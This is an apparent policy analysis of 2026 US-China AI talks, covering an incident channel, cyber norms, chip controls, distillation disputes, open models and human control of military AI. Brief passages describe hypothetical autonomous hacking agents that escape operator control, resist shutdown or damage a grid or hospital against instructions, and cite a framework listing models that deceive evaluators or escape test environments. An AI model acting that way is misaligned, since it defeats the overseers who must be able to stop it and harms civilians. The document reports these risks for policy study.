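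Safeguards on AI models can also make cyberattacks harder to analyse. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* reports that Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models to analyse the break-in, but their safeguards against hacking blocked the work, so it turned to Chinese open models. Chinese researchers told Global Times that asking foreign models security questions can lead to identity checks or suspended accounts. Technicians at both ends of the incident channel would need tools that will examine malicious code, or the traces the other side sends may be of little use.

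### Neither side will stop spying

The two governments will keep breaking into each other's networks whatever they agree about accidents. Healey and Snyder write in *Persistent Engagement and the Illusion of Cyber Equilibrium* (2026) that Xi believes China must steal technology and be able to threaten American infrastructure, while Washington does not want to give up its lead in hacking. Since 2018, US Cyber Command has followed a strategy of *persistent engagement*, or constant operations against its rivals. The strategy's supporters expect repeated contact to teach each side the other's limits. Healey and Snyder doubt this, because each side regards its own operations as acceptable and the other's as treacherous.

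AI agents are becoming part of this work. In its March 2026 cyber strategy, the White House promises to adopt them quickly for network defence and "disruption", according to Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*. The article summarises a report from the think tank IAPS on agents that could run whole hacking campaigns by themselves, at a level that now takes tens of experienced hackers several months. Operators might lose control of these agents because of a design flaw, enemy interference or unexpected interactions between agents. Agents built to survive an enemy's defences could also be hard to switch off.

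The calculation above left out the possibility that an intelligence agency sends an AI agent into a Chinese power company to look around, and the agent shuts down part of the grid against its instructions. Although the blackout would be an accident, an honest warning would require admitting to deliberate spying, and it is hard to imagine either government doing that. The agency could still pass on instructions for stopping the agent without explaining how it knew them. The Chinese would guess how, but they would restore power sooner.

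Officials who receive a warning may not know enough about their own side's operations either. Healey and Singh (2025), in *Amplifiers and Dampeners of Cyber Escalation*, note that an attack that shocks most of a government may be a proportionate response to one of that government's own operations, which only a few of its officials know about. The duty officer at the civilian end of an incident channel would rarely be one of those officials.

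### Forbidden targets and forbidden acts

If spying cannot be stopped, the two governments might at least agree to put some targets off limits. Both have already accepted norms that support this idea. In 2015 a group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States and China, agreed at the United Nations on 11 voluntary norms for states in cyberspace. These include not intentionally damaging another country's critical infrastructure in violation of international law, not knowingly letting others use their territory for wrongful cyber operations, and encouraging people to report vulnerabilities responsibly.

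The norms on infrastructure and territory cover only acts done "intentionally" or "knowingly". If a laboratory's agent escaped and disabled a hospital, the laboratory would not have acted intentionally or knowingly, so its government could say that it had kept to the norms. The infrastructure norm also covers only damage, and hackers who enter a water utility and wait have not damaged anything yet. It therefore leaves out accidents and preparations for sabotage, which worry Washington and Beijing most. In IAPS's *In Foreign Affairs*, Brianna Rosen and Jam Kraprayoon argue more generally that existing rules were not designed for autonomous cyber-agents.

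Two newer proposals would add to the norms. Xiao suggests that the two countries identify protected categories of critical infrastructure and explore voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities. The Just Security article proposes an international promise not to use autonomous agents against nuclear command systems, and a statement that the existing norms on infrastructure and civilian targets also apply to agents. It argues that a complete ban on such agents is unlikely to succeed, because the incentives to use them are very strong and earlier attempts at cyber arms control have achieved almost nothing.

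A promise not to attack certain targets would be easier to check than a promise not to take certain actions. If the US and China each promised never to release an agent that copies itself without limit, neither could inspect the agents in the other's intelligence agencies, and each would learn of a violation only after such an agent was released. If they promised to stay out of each other's hospital networks, the hospitals' own technicians could look for intruders.

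The promise would have to forbid entering the networks, not just damaging them. Borghard and Lonergan cite an assessment by planners at US Cyber Command that the first 90 per cent of the work is the same for reconnaissance, defence and attack. A technician who finds a foreign intruder in a hospital's network therefore can't tell whether it came to copy records or to shut down the wards. Under a ban on all entry, the victim wouldn't need to know the intruder's purpose, but would still have to work out who the intruder was, and either government could deny responsibility.

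Hospitals are easy to agree to leave alone, since neither side gains much from spying on them. The two governments would probably have more trouble agreeing on power grids and ports, which are useful targets in a war. China would have to stop threatening American infrastructure, and the United States would have to give up its own options against China. Both have a strong interest in leaving nuclear command systems alone, because an intrusion there could look like preparation for a first strike, but neither will give the other a list of the networks involved. In the collection by Xiao and colleagues, Sun writes that the two sides are unlikely to be open about nuclear weapons soon and recommends starting with less sensitive subjects.

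Even a short list of off-limits targets could make warnings easier to believe. If both sides stayed out of hospitals for several years, an intrusion into one would look less like a deliberate attack, though a single proven violation would undo much of this benefit. The government receiving a warning might start by putting the chance of an attack at 50 per cent instead of 90, and the evidence in the calculation would then lower it to 10 per cent.

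The incentive to comply with the list would have to come from outside it. Healey and Snyder credit sustained political pressure, not a military operation, for the fall in Chinese commercial theft around the time of the 2015 bilateral agreement. American and Chinese leaders would need to treat an intrusion into a protected hospital as an issue for the whole relationship between their countries.

Each government could also take a useful step alone. The Just Security article recommends that high-risk operations with autonomous agents require approval at the highest level and a written risk assessment, as covert action already does in the United States. This would reduce reckless operations and give leaders a record to consult before they assured the other side that an agent was not theirs.

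### How often cyberattacks escalate

Most research suggests that governments rarely retaliate hard against cyberattacks, which would make all these obstacles matter less. Borghard and Lonergan cite Brandon Valeriano and colleagues' survey of incidents between rival states from 2000 to 2014, in which most responses were about as severe as the original incident. Borghard and Lonergan know of only two cases in which a state answered hacking with military force. The United States used drones against Islamic State hackers in 2015, and Israel bombed Hamas hackers in 2019. Both targets were non-state groups with little ability to retaliate.

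Borghard and Lonergan give four reasons for this restraint:

1. A government may have no cyberattack ready when it wants to retaliate. It first needs access to the right network and a tool made for the target, and such tools rarely last six months before a fix makes them useless.
2. The effects of a cyberattack are uncertain and often small.
3. Using a tool reveals it, so a government may prefer to save it or keep spying with it.
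4. Most cyberattacks do too little damage to justify a military response.

War-game simulations and surveys in *What do we know about cyber escalation?* (Jensen and Valeriano, 2019) likewise suggest that cyber operations can give leaders a way out of a crisis by letting them respond without force. Valeriano also worked on the incident survey, so these findings are less independent than they may look. The Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* argues that claims about calming effects are of very limited use in crises where war is already a real possibility.

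Healey and Singh divide experts into "doubters", who rely on the historical record, and "worriers", who think the future could be much worse. They conclude from the record that conflict has grown steadily more intense within cyberspace but has not yet spread beyond it. They suspect this is partly because the major cyber powers generally did not go to war with each other during that period. If so, the average of the past 25 years could be a poor guide in a crisis over Taiwan.

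AI weakens some of the reasons for restraint. A model that can find thousands of software flaws in a few weeks might give a government something to retaliate with much sooner, which undermines the first reason. An agent that spreads through many hospitals could do enough damage to undermine the fourth. The Just Security article adds that past operations rarely escalated partly because people could pause or abort them. It argues that autonomous agents are unlikely to overturn the general pattern but could make accidental escalation harder to contain. AI can also help defenders, and the Irregular Warfare Initiative argues that it may make cyberspace more stable in the long run, after a dangerous period in which attackers have the advantage.

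The research is still encouraging for an incident channel. In the earlier example of an American agent in a Chinese hospital, the danger came from leaders who felt they had to respond within hours. Governments have usually taken longer than that and responded in kind, which leaves time to ask for logs and check them. Even a receiver who still thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of an attack may prefer to wait if waiting does little harm.

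Healey and Singh warn, however, that when a government takes months to detect an attack, trace it and choose a response, the other side may not connect the response with its cause and may see it as unprovoked. They add that rivals have few direct ways to explain an attack that spread further than anyone intended. A channel could help with this even when the first warning fails to convince. If China had already told Washington that it blamed an American agent for an August hospital shutdown, American officials would at least have some idea why a Chinese response came in November.

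## What the talks are for and how rivalry limits them

The incident channel is one part of the AI dialogue, and the two governments have said little about the rest. In his speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, The Straits Times reported. Beijing had not published its own agenda by early September, and Xiao wrote that this left the United States to shape much of the discussion. Outside experts have proposed several aims for the dialogue and disagree mainly about whether the two sides should bargain.

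### Exchange, crisis management or leverage

MacCarthy and Schonander propose regular meetings where technical experts from the relevant agencies would share how they test models and reduce risks. The two sides would not bargain, and neither country would make its own precautions depend on the other's. The experts would first discuss AI that helps hackers, AI that helps people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors such as defective code that could badly damage critical infrastructure. They might discuss limits on releasing models later, once they had restored a minimum of trust.

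Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, calls a similar approach "AI safety in parallel". Each government would make its AI safer for the sake of its own security, whatever the other did. The talks would help each side learn from the other's experience, which is mostly in technical research for the Americans and in regulation for the Chinese. They would also show each side how seriously the other takes a given risk. If Chinese officials say they are testing for some danger, the Americans can't take their word for it, but a detailed conversation often reveals whether the officials have thought about the problem. Sheehan admits that the approach may not be enough.

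Triolo wants the talks to prepare for emergencies. MacCarthy and Schonander quote his proposal for a "crisis management mechanism" with red lines on AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity, autonomous military escalation, the theft of models and their use by non-state actors. They think this is too ambitious for the next phase. A red line is a commitment, and each side would have to decide what to do if the other crossed it.

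McGuire, who led AI policy towards China at Biden's National Security Council, also wants commitments, but only after the United States has extended its lead in AI. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written shortly before the Beijing summit, he argues that China will not accept real limits on its AI while it thinks it can catch up. He would therefore restrict the dialogue to safety and tighten export controls until the American lead, which he put at eight months, grew to 18 or 24 months. He thinks China would then fear American AI enough to want limits on it, and would be more likely to comply with limits on its own AI.

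The United States would have the least reason to accept limits when its lead was largest. McGuire concedes that China "would have little leverage" in such a negotiation, so the United States would have to restrain itself more or less voluntarily.

Sceptics doubt that any agreement would hold. In *Xi Comes to Washington*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Harding (2026) warns US officials not to expect guardrails to restrain China if nobody can enforce or verify them, and opposes any deal that weakens chip controls. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* argues that a country that keeps its promises is at a disadvantage if the other can break them undetected. This is an argument against signing agreements, and the institute does not object to talks.

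Shortly before the Beijing summit, Stokes and Remler (2026) recommended a dialogue on military AI, even though Remler, a former State Department official, had seen the Geneva talks fail. They argued that Washington would at least look responsible if China withdrew or grandstanded.

McGuire's colleague at the Council on Foreign Relations, Sebastian Mallaby, takes the opposite view on chips. He calls export controls "an act of aggression" and thinks Washington should consider loosening them in exchange for a safety pact, according to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*. Few American experts agree. Singer of the Carnegie Endowment wants Washington to reject any such deal, and Sheehan would walk away from the talks if chips were all the Chinese side wanted. Sheehan argues that a government that adopted safety measures only as a half-hearted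 concession would not make real progress on a problem that keeps changing.

### What Beijing asks for

On 28 September a foreign reporter suggested to Guo, the Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson, that the new arrangement followed the American preference for a narrow focus on safety. Guo avoided the comparison and said that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, and that the dialogue with Washington was part of a relationship based on respect, fairness and equal footing, Sputnik's Chinese service reported.

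Xiao recommends that the two governments avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue, and that researchers who take part should not have to fear trouble with later travel. Xiao also criticises Washington for wanting to discuss shared risks while treating Chinese AI as a threat, and Beijing for requesting substantive technical talks without saying publicly what they should achieve. A Tsinghua scholar quoted in the newsletter AI Safety in China thought a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic and preferred narrow subjects such as safety testing and joint exercises, which is close to what MacCarthy and Schonander want.

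Other Chinese commentators suspect Washington's motives. Chen Xia, a columnist in Shandong province, expected the September talks to produce "a handful of toothless risk management clauses". He wrote that Washington wanted global rules that would put other countries at a permanent disadvantage, according to Asia Times. McGuire reports that Chinese military strategists are similarly suspicious. They describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and believe that Soviet concessions to Washington helped weaken the Soviet Union.

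There is evidence that Beijing takes the risks seriously, although the American delegates in Geneva thought it dismissed them. A Chinese technical committee's latest AI safety framework lists, among its risks, models that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators or escape from test environments, according to The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*. The framework is non-binding guidance. A column in Jewish World Review cites a count by the research group Concordia AI showing that China's monthly output of papers on frontier AI safety rose by roughly 60 per cent between June 2025 and April 2026. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium thinks Beijing takes the risks seriously but rejects the idea that its own progress is the problem, according to Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version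 of It*.

### Chip controls

The United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips and the machines that make them since October 2022. It relaxed the rules a little in January 2026, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case. Buyers had to screen their customers, and the chips had to pass independent tests in the United States. China was not eager to buy. According to NCAFP (2026), an American foreign policy group, this was partly because China worried that the chips would create new security weaknesses.

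A Chinese company that cannot buy a chip can still rent time on one in a foreign data centre. On 16 November BIS issued a rule to restrict this. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give a Chinese company access to more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule can also apply to chips already in a data centre if the centre later starts renting them out in this way. Most shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil also need licences now, because Washington thinks buyers there may pass them on to China.

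BIS's *News and Updates* (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Treasury Secretary Bessent leads the AI dialogue. The rule came out six days after his speech on cooperation and a day before Trump was due in Shenzhen. According to ChinaTechNews' *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026), Guo accused the United States of stretching the meaning of national security, and China promised any countermeasures it thought necessary.

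American policy in November therefore looked something like McGuire's plan, combining safety talks with tighter controls elsewhere. Remote access was one of the loopholes he wanted to close. But the government still allowed some H200 sales, which falls short of "maximum pressure". Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, describes a choice between making deals with China and strictly enforcing the controls, and calls a middle path more likely than either.

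Trade Representative Greer, who attended the New York talks in September, said that nobody raised US chip controls in the discussion of AI, according to The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026). In Geneva, the Chinese side had talked almost entirely about them. Chan thinks that Beijing has grown more confident in its own chips. The research firm TrendForce expects Chinese suppliers to take nearly 80 per cent of the country's AI server market in 2026, and the foreign share to fall from 34 to 21 per cent.

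This seems to conflict with McGuire's figure that China will produce only about 2 per cent as much AI computing power as American firms this year. Both figures could be right, because Chinese companies can dominate their home market while it remains short of chips. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that a United Nations scientific panel put China's share of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers at roughly 15 per cent, against 75 for the United States. If Chan is right, Beijing's confidence must rest mostly on where its industry is heading. Triolo's simpler explanation for the silence is that neither government wants people at home to think it has made a concession.

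### The distillation charge

Distillation costs a company much less than developing the same abilities from scratch. American companies object when a competitor distills their models without permission.

OpenAI and Anthropic accused Chinese firms of this in early 2026, and the White House made the same accusation in April, three weeks before the Beijing summit, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The dispute worsened in July, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Xiao describes shock in Silicon Valley at how close the model came to the best American ones. Bessent then suggested sanctions against Chinese AI companies.

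In a joint advisory on 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens (small pieces of text) from American models since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). The agencies said the companies had done so "likely with Chinese government awareness", a phrase that The Standard's *US accuses Chinese AI firms of maliciously copying American technology* also reports, but did not say that Beijing had ordered it. Z.ai's open model had helped to contain the Hugging Face break-in less than two months earlier.

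China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless the next day. It said Washington was politicising a normal technical and commercial issue and wanted a monopoly on computing power, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry had made similar arguments about Kimi K3. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, a translation by a Georgetown University research centre, notes that the ministry flatly denied that Chinese firms had distilled American models while arguing that distillation was widespread in both countries. The claim that distillation is widespread is consistent with the denial, but it suggests that the ministry would see little wrong if the accusation were true.

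Reuters had reported that Washington would raise the matter in the AI dialogue, but it appears in neither government's list of September results. The dispute also involves safety. In April the White House warned that distillation can remove a model's guardrails. It meant guardrails that keep answers politically neutral, but a copy could just as well lose those that stop a model from helping hackers.

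### Models that nobody can recall

The developer of an open model (also called an *open-weight* model) publishes the numbers the model learned in training, so users can retrain it to answer requests that it used to refuse. If the developer later discovers something dangerous in the model, it can publish a better version, but neither the developer nor its government can delete the copies that users have already downloaded.

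Roughly 70 per cent of the modified models on Hugging Face now build on Chinese ones, according to Trivium. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* reports an evaluation in which Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 refused requests for help with biological weapons less reliably than American models did. But users can train the refusals out of an open model, so how much information it can provide about making a weapon probably matters more.

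MacCarthy and Schonander advise against asking China to restrict its open models, even though Bessent's original aim for the talks seems to require it. Beijing would suspect the US of trying to hold back China's AI industry, and the US government's AI plan of July 2025 praised open models for their "geostrategic value". MacCarthy and Schonander would prefer the two countries to work on making open models safer, which is an unsolved technical problem.

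A government can stop an open model only before its release, so the testing methods Bessent wants to exchange would be especially useful for Chinese developers. Sheehan warns that such exchanges are delicate, because working out how to test for a dangerous ability can come close to working out how to build it. If officials judged the details too risky to share, they could still discuss their general approach to testing.

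### Slowing down

Washington and Beijing both rejected Amodei's September call for slower frontier AI development. China Daily called it a "self-serving bid for profit", according to Trivium. In July, Trump had said of the AI race that "whoever wins that race is probably going to win". Lonergan notes that China's latest five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology.

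The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two governments to use their dialogue to discuss a slower pace of AI development. Anthropic has argued that the American lead makes caution possible. In a policy memo summarised by Domino Theory, the company warned that if Chinese models caught up, companies in both countries would rush out products and both governments would hesitate to regulate. Triolo replied that the memo does not explain how safety talks would survive the tighter controls it recommends.

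Another doubt about Anthropic's argument is whether a government would be willing to use the time for caution that a lead provides. In 2026, the US government refused to slow down even though the country was several months ahead, according to estimates by McGuire and others.

A joint slowdown would also need some form of inspection because, as R Street points out, an AI programme that complies with a treaty looks the same from outside as one that violates it. Amodei has proposed placing independent evaluators inside laboratories, with continuing access while a model is in training. Neither country requires this. Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but the technology analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that current rules give outside evaluators no continuing role during development. Neither government seems likely to admit the other's inspectors before it requires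 independent evaluation domestically.

### Keeping safety apart from trade

McGuire wants very different things from the dialogue than MacCarthy and Schonander do, but all three agree that it should not cover export controls. Kimmel, in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, agrees and would leave such disputes to the economic talks. Mallaby wants to link AI safety and export controls, as Chinese officials did in 2024.

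Xiao's warning about sanctions before a meeting offers a rough test of whether the separation can work. Three times in 2026, the US government took a hostile step over AI shortly before meeting with China.

| American step | What followed | Time between |
|---|---|---|
| 23 April: The White House accuses China of stealing AI secrets | 13 May: Beijing summit begins | 20 days |
| 8 September: Agencies accuse six Chinese companies of distillation | 20 September: AI talks in New York | 12 days |
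| 16 November: New rule on remote access to chips | 17 November: Trump due in Shenzhen for a meeting with Xi | 1 day |

China protested, but all three meetings went ahead. It evidently tolerates more than Xiao would like, at least when a meeting between the presidents is at stake. However, only one of the three steps was an actual restriction, and 2026 had unusually many summits. China might find it easier to cancel an AI meeting in a year with fewer summits. Kimmel, a former US diplomat, lists several dialogues that ended because of unrelated crises, such as the one over Pelosi's visit to Taiwan.

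The two governments can keep chips off the agenda, but Bessent and He Lifeng still handle both AI and trade. Triolo said in September that Chinese officials would treat any new controls as a breach of the Busan truce and retaliate strongly, with limits on rare earths, according to The Korea Times. Bessent and He would then have to settle a trade war before they could discuss AI testing.

### Who gains from talking

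McGuire believes China sees AI safety talks as a way to get technology it needs to catch up, while Chen Xia believes the United States sees them as a way to keep China behind. Exchanging techniques tends to help the country that is behind, since it has more to learn, so the modest exchange that MacCarthy and Schonander favour should worry Americans more. Limits on development tend to help the country that is ahead, so the constraints that McGuire hopes for should worry the Chinese.

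There is little evidence that talks have helped China catch up so far. China won no relief from chip controls at the Geneva meeting, and Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to its most advanced model. If the American accusations are true, Chinese companies have gained far more from distillation and smuggled chips than they could from a meeting about testing.

Sheehan suggests sharing a technique, even with an adversary, if it improves safety much more than capability, for example by making a model 25 per cent safer and only 2 per cent more capable. Nobody can measure safety that precisely, so officials would argue about each case, but the rule would exclude much of what worries McGuire.

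The country that is ahead can also learn from the talks. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) cites Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, who said that talks show Washington where Chinese AI is going and where it has failed. Chu added that without them, the United States would find it harder to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". This argument may persuade American hawks, but it will also give Chinese officials who read it another reason to say little in the talks.

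### From small steps to larger ones

MacCarthy and Schonander expect regular technical contact to build enough trust for more ambitious steps. To test such expectations, Kimmel asked 13 people to rate 12 possible subjects for official talks on their value and the chance of progress. Seven were former American officials who had taken part in talks with China, and the other six came from private dialogues or AI safety work.

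Both groups thought cooperation was valuable, but the former officials, who had negotiated with Beijing, were less hopeful than the other group about nearly every subject. They rated only two above 50 per cent for feasibility: nuclear risk and the use of new models to fix flaws in open-source software. The survey was very small, and Kimmel found the participants through professional contacts and referrals.

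The best example of progress from small beginnings is the Lima statement on nuclear weapons, which followed years of private talks. McGuire doubts it can be repeated. He calls nuclear weapons "likely a class of one", because he can't think of another military capability for which both countries would willingly give up the advantages of AI.

McGuire also points out that Washington and Moscow achieved nothing substantive in their nuclear negotiations until the Cuban missile crisis frightened them. Within nine months of the crisis, they agreed on the hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests. He thinks China's leaders lack a comparable experience, and that waiting for an AI disaster to provide one would be a reckless gamble.

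The record since April 2026 is a little more encouraging. Mythos and the break-in at Hugging Face were far less frightening than the missile crisis, yet within six months the two governments went from no official talks to a dialogue and a promised incident channel. Neither had to limit its AI to get that far, however, so it is unclear whether they would accept harder terms.

Even a real disaster might not help the talks. Schaefer thinks a major security incident could persuade Beijing to restrict open models, but that China's handling of COVID-19 suggests it would close itself off rather than share what had happened. If so, the two governments would need to agree before a disaster on what to tell each other, because Beijing might be much less willing to talk afterwards.

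## Human control of military AI and the Shenzhen meeting of November 2026

Trump and Xi held their third meeting of 2026 on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, China. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and he counted this among the trip's major achievements. If he was right, the agreement is the two countries' broadest understanding on military AI so far, since the one reached in Lima in 2024 covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

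Bessent described the agreement in three ways, all quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026):

- Humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes".
- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
- "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

These are three different rules. The first applies to every military decision an AI system makes. The second covers only major actions, but seems to apply from start to finish. The third requires a person to take part in launching a major operation, but the AI could run it from then on. Bessent was answering questions on television, so it may be unfair to read his words as closely as the text of a treaty, but neither government has published a more careful version.

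### What is in writing

According to the Chinese readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together against AI safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The readout presents this as Xi's view, not as an agreement, and does not mention weapons or armed forces. The only new agreement it records is to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability".

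At the White House on 20 November, Trump said that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". He did not explain what the guardrails would be or when the two governments would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). When NBC asked what minimal guardrails would involve, he replied that he and Xi had not gone into definitions, according to Realitatea's Romanian report, *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*. He did not say the guardrails would be limited to military AI.

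This was still a change for Trump, who had resisted limits on AI. But in Shenzhen he told the other leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, VOA reported. He seems willing to make rules with Xi that he would not accept from a larger group.

The Shenzhen meeting produced one joint text, a declaration that Trump, Xi and Putin adopted when they met there on the same day. It covers strategic stability, oil supplies and reform of the United Nations, among other subjects. The published summaries do not list AI.

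| Words | Who used them | Written text |
|---|---|---|
| AI "always remains under human control" | Xi, speaking to Trump | Chinese readout, as Xi's own view |
| Humans involved in military decisions; no autonomous AI for "major military actions" | Bessent, on CNBC | None |
| "Joint guardrails" | Trump, at the White House | None |
| An action plan for "strategic stability" | Both sides, according to China | Chinese readout, without the plan's contents |

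Bessent's account may well be accurate, since he was in the room and Xi's remark about human control is consistent with it. But UDN's list of the officials who accompanied the presidents includes both countries' top diplomats and several finance and trade officials, with no defence minister or general on either side, which is an unusual group to settle a rule about weapons. The two presidents probably agreed on a general principle in a few sentences, and Bessent then put it into his own words.

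China has been willing to address military AI in writing. In late November its foreign minister, Wang Yi, and his Dutch counterpart, Tom Berendsen, issued a joint statement in Beijing that supported stronger international governance of military AI and a role for the United Nations. Huang Jing, a Shanghai professor, called this a very positive sign, according to the Egyptian news site El Balad, which cited the South China Morning Post. The Dutch statement was easier to write than a written version of Bessent's third sentence would have been, because it did not commit China to a limit on its own forces, as Bessent's sentence would have.

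### Whether the November dialogue took place

China's Ministry of Commerce said in September that the next AI dialogue would take place by the end of November, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Only UDN gave an exact date, reporting beforehand that the two sides had settled on 27 November and had been working out the agenda and participant list, partly online.

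By 5 December, neither government seems to have announced that the dialogue had happened or been postponed. The silence is unusual for the Ministry of Commerce, which publicised the first AI dialogue within days. It also announced on 25 November that two days of farm trade talks between the two countries had ended the day before, according to Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026).

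The two sides may have met quietly, or they may count Shenzhen as the promised exchange, since Bessent and He were both there and Bessent had said beforehand that the leaders' meeting would advance the dialogue. They may also have missed the date. Relations over AI were poor by then. On 1 December the ministry complained about the new American rule on renting chips abroad and US Treasury sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups accused of stealing trade secrets, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US 'business risk advisory'*. Bessent is therefore responsible for both the dialogue and the sanctions. No official has publicly connected the sanctions with the silence about the talks.

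There is no public sign that the incident channel is working either. In September, US Secretary of State Marco Rubio said it was still a concept, according to a commentary on the Chinese technology site Huxiu. By 17 November, officials had still not said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The two governments may have set up contacts privately, but it is hard to count the channel as open when neither will describe it.

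The next obvious occasion for news is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time in 2026.

### American and Chinese rules on autonomous weapons

The main American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. It requires commanders and operators to be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not require a person to approve every shot, though people often think it does. A commander who understands what a weapon will do and decides where and when to activate it may have exercised enough judgment, even if the weapon then picks its own targets.

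Most of the directive is about procedure. Senior Pentagon officials must review a new autonomous weapon before development and again before use in the field. They check, among other things, that the weapon has been through realistic tests and that operators can understand its controls. Some weapons are exempt, including supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden attacks by missiles or other objects. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

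China has published no comparable rule for its own forces. Its position has to be worked out mainly from the papers it gave to the UN weapons talks in 2018 and 2022. The 2022 paper divides autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and would ban only the second group. An unacceptable weapon has five characteristics:

1. It carries enough explosive or other means to kill.
2. It works without any human intervention or control during its entire task.
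3. Nobody can stop it once it has started.
4. It kills and injures regardless of conditions, circumstances and targets.
5. It learns from its surroundings and develops abilities beyond what people expected.

On the natural reading, a weapon is unacceptable only if it has all five characteristics, and almost no weapon would. An army has little use for a weapon that it can't stop and that may attack its own soldiers, and the laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks. A Chinese drone that found and killed people by itself would be acceptable as long as an operator could call it back and it attacked only certain kinds of target.

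China's wording therefore sounds stricter than the American wording, but it would rule out very little and would not stop China from building autonomous weapons. The American directive rules out no type of weapon, though it gives officials a reason to reject a bad one.

Both governments go further on nuclear weapons. The Biden administration's 2022 nuclear policy review committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use them. The word "informing" could cover the warnings a president receives, which the Lima statement leaves out.

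### The weapons talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a single country can block a new rule.

At the April 2018 meeting, China said it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. The same day, the Chinese air force released details of a competition for swarms of autonomous drones, as the researcher Elsa Kania noted in Lawfare. The two announcements are compatible under the five characteristics, because a swarm that its operators can recall falls outside the ban.

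The United States has consistently opposed a new treaty and argued that existing laws of war are enough. It has also resisted the phrase "human control" in these talks. American diplomats prefer "human judgment", because a person can make a sound decision to use a weapon without controlling each thing it does. Xi's readout therefore uses a phrase that Washington has tried for years to keep out of weapons rules, although Biden accepted it for nuclear weapons in Lima.

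The United States preferred a non-binding declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which it launched in 2023. More than 50 countries have endorsed it, but China has not. In December 2023 the United States voted for a UN General Assembly resolution asking for a report on autonomous weapons, and China abstained. In 2025 the Trump administration voted against a similar resolution. Reuters reported that both countries declined to sign a declaration on military AI at a summit in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026.

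On 21 November 2026, two days after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to write them. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), the governments left open whether the rules would be legally binding. The United States had proposed five years of work towards a non-binding agreement.

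Neither Washington nor Beijing blocked the decision, though there is little else to commend in their conduct. The expert text will have to describe what a person must know and be able to do when using an autonomous weapon. The two governments could still use that description in an understanding between themselves without accepting a treaty.

### Three tests of the Shenzhen formula

Bessent's three sentences lead to different conclusions when applied to real military decisions. TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be* notes that the governments still have to decide which operations are "major" and how much human participation is enough.

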